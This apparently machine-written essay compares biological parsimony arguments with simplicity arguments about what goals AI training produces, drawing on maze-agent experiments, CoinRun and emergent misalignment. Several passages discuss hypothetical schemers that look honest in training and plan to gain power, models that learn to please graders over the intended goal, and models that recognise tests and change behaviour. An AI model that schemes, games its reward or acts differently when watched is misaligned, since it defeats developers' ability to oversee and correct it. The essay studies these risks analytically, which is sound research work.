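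It also isn't obvious how many settings there are. *The behavioral selection model* points out that developers may use only a few kinds of reward, such as automated tests and a network that scores answers. In that case, a model could earn full reward with one motive for each kind of reward, even if it trained on thousands of tasks.

A better argument for a general goal is that training on each new kind of task strengthens whatever already works there. Unlike a narrow habit, a general motive can therefore gain strength from every task. The comment on *Physics of RL* adds that this argument holds only if what training changes on one task carries over to others. Experiments with emergent misalignment suggest that it carries over only partly, since bad behaviour spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks such as tutoring and criticising.

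Even the number of goals depends on how we describe a model. *The behavioral selection model* acknowledges that its definition of a motive is so broad that any AI can be described as a collection of motives, one for each situation. The maze agents show that this problem arises in practice. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. In about 90 per cent of the pairs they had set aside for testing, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. We could say that each agent has one goal, to reach the object with the highest score, or that it has a separate taste for each colour and shape. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour.

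Carlsmith uses "simplicity realism" for the view that the different measures all imperfectly capture the same underlying simplicity. He thinks this view may have some merit, since different measures often seem to agree, but he doesn't want to assume it. Without that assumption, a forecaster who says that one goal is simpler than many habits has to specify what they are counting and show that training is sensitive to it.

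### When the reward is wrong

Condition D covers cases where none of the hypotheses is true or the number of free parameters grows with the data. Both can happen with learned goals, and faulty reward creates a related problem.

In the earlier example, the proxy was 50 bits shorter than the true rule but eventually lost its lead because of its errors. Faulty reward can make the intended goal lose its lead in the same way. Suppose that graders score one answer in 100 wrongly. The intended goal doesn't fit those wrong scores. The goal of pleasing the graders fits every score, but takes 50 bits more to describe. If each mismatch again carries a 7-bit penalty, the goal of pleasing the graders overtakes the intended one after about 714 cases, and its lead keeps growing.

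The result looks like Felsenstein's, because more data of the same kind makes the unwanted answer more certain. But parsimony fails in his case because it ignores some of the evidence, while here the evidence itself supports the wrong goal. A preference for simplicity even helps maintain the intended goal for a while. Marty and colleagues saw a similar reversal when their networks switched from using the shapes of digits to using watermarks.

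A bias towards simplicity can also cause the faulty reward. Developers often train a separate network on people's preferences and use its scores as the reward. Suppose people usually prefer accurate answers, which also tend to be long. If length predicts the preferences almost as well as accuracy does, the theory of Elliott and colleagues implies that the scoring network will favour whichever pattern is simpler. They expect further training on those scores to amplify any resulting error.

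By contrast, a forecaster's list of candidate AI goals may not include the true answer. Redwood Research argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make several similar goals plausible. One is to seek influence over the model's future behaviour, which usually requires earning reward but sometimes requires giving it up. A list of single goals would not have covered the CoinRun agents, because their two components had learned different proxies.

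A forecaster could try to avoid leaving anything out by allowing a separate motive for every situation, just as the no-common-mechanism model gives every character its own rate of change on every branch. This approach would fit any record of behaviour perfectly, but it could not predict what the AI would do in a new situation, because the motive there would be unknown.

### Goals that behaviour cannot separate

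Condition E, that the data cannot distinguish between the hypotheses, holds for an honest model and a perfect schemer. For ordinary proxies, it often holds only until developers change the training data, for instance by moving the coin in CoinRun. This matters because, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses, models that behave identically in training can lead to radically different outcomes afterwards, depending on their motives.

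Felsenstein's theorem is therefore a poor guide to the hardest case, because the characters in his example contain the answer. Williams's musk oxen are a better comparison, because he needed evidence about how selection works, just as a forecaster needs evidence about the biases of training or about what is inside the model.

*The behavioral selection model* notes that schemers might have trouble telling a test from a real opportunity to gain power, and might give themselves away. Condition E would then hold only for skilled schemers.

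### Where the comparison breaks down

Parsimony is a rule biologists use to choose between trees, while simplicity bias is a property of training itself. Preferring the shortest tree has no effect on how evolution happened, but a bias of training towards simple goals would make models' goals simpler. Parsimony can also pick the wrong tree, whereas the goal that training produces is the model's goal even if the developers didn't want it. Condition B therefore matters most to the forecaster, who may be counting something that has no influence on training.

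Biologists also have only one history of life to study. Apart from experiments with viruses and fast-breeding organisms, they can't rerun evolution with one thing changed. Brown and Young could train hundreds of agents and vary the goals and their order. Researchers can also look inside a network for structures related to its motives, as they did with emergent misalignment. These are large advantages, but developers can't afford to train their biggest models hundreds of times, and results from small agents may not apply to those models.

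A model that recognises a test may change its behaviour in response, a problem biologists don't face when they read DNA. Models may also think about their own goals and revise them, which has no obvious equivalent in the evolution of DNA. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* lists such reflection among the important influences that the behavioral selection model leaves out.

The biggest difference is that biologists had workable models of change, which allowed Felsenstein to calculate when parsimony would fail. Brown and Young have built a first model of this kind for the goals of their maze agents. In it, each colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its colour and shape values. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until the object's value reaches a fixed level. Features that the network learns more easily get a larger share of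 the increase.

In a simplified version of the model, suppose that the fixed level is 1, all the values start at zero, and shape is twice as *salient* as colour, meaning that the network picks it up more readily. The shares depend on the square of the salience, so shape gets four fifths of any increase. An agent trains on red crosses and then on red diamonds:

| Feature | Value after red crosses | Value after red diamonds |
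|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0.64 |
| Red | 0.20 | 0.36 |

When the second stage begins, a red diamond is already worth 0.2 because it is red, so its value rises by only 0.8. Diamonds end up with a value of 0.64, compared with 0.80 if the agent had trained only on them. Crosses keep their old value because nothing in the second stage reduces it. The agent should therefore still prefer a blue cross to a blue diamond, even though its latest training rewarded only diamonds. Training in the opposite order would make it prefer the blue diamond.

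Brown and Young estimated the salience of each feature from the agents' behaviour, much as biologists estimate branch lengths from DNA, so this prediction doesn't require anyone to decide whether a cross is simpler than a diamond. The full model has 57 parameters, which they fitted to all 298 agents at once. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. However, a version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so the model may not capture the effects of order properly. The experiment also used only one type of network and one training run for each sequence of goals.

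Elliott and colleagues give a reason to doubt that such a model will work for larger systems. They argue that a system's behavior can change in kind during training, as it moves from one algorithm to a completely different one. A model in which values rise smoothly could fit the data well until such a change and then fail without warning.

### Benign goals are no easier to infer

The same conditions weaken simplicity arguments for benign goals. A developer who sees a model being helpful in 100 different settings may conclude that it wants to help. But if reward has instead taught the model 100 independent habits, each 99 per cent likely to produce helpful behaviour in its setting, the whole record is only about 2.7 times less probable than it would be under a single cause that always produces such behaviour. That single cause could also be a desire for reward or a plan to gain power later,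 either of which would produce the same record.

One argument for honest models is that they can reuse a concept of honesty they already have, and another is that they don't need to work out when to pretend. Both may be true, but nobody has measured how much either advantage changes the outcome of training, so condition B is as much a problem here as it is for schemers. The second argument also relies on counting reasoning steps instead of the length of the goal, and condition C applies to that choice too. Faulty reward also counts directly against honest models that do what the developers intended.

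If the simplicity argument for schemers fails, that doesn't make honesty the default. Someone who rejects a short description as evidence that a model is a schemer can't accept one as evidence that it is honest, unless they can show that training treats the two cases differently.

Cladists objected that models of evolution can be wrong, and the same objection applies to whatever replaces simplicity arguments about AI goals. Even careful defenders of a method have had to revise their reasons for it. Sober (1987), in *Parsimony, Likelihood, and the Principle of the Common Cause*, showed that a justification of parsimony he had suggested three years earlier was incomplete. *The behavioral selection model* warns that its approach may be of little use if advanced AIs eventually do most of the work of developing their successors, because they could shape the new models' motives in much finer detail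 than training does now.

Biologists deal with this by comparing several models that are wrong in different ways, as they did with Strepsiptera. Brown and Young began doing this for AI goals by testing four alternatives to their model on the same agents. One alternative, which assumed that only the last stage of training mattered, predicted the agents' preferences less well than their own model did. Researchers would need to make similar comparisons for language models, but nobody seems to have even one model that calculates the probability of a language model's goal from a record of its training.
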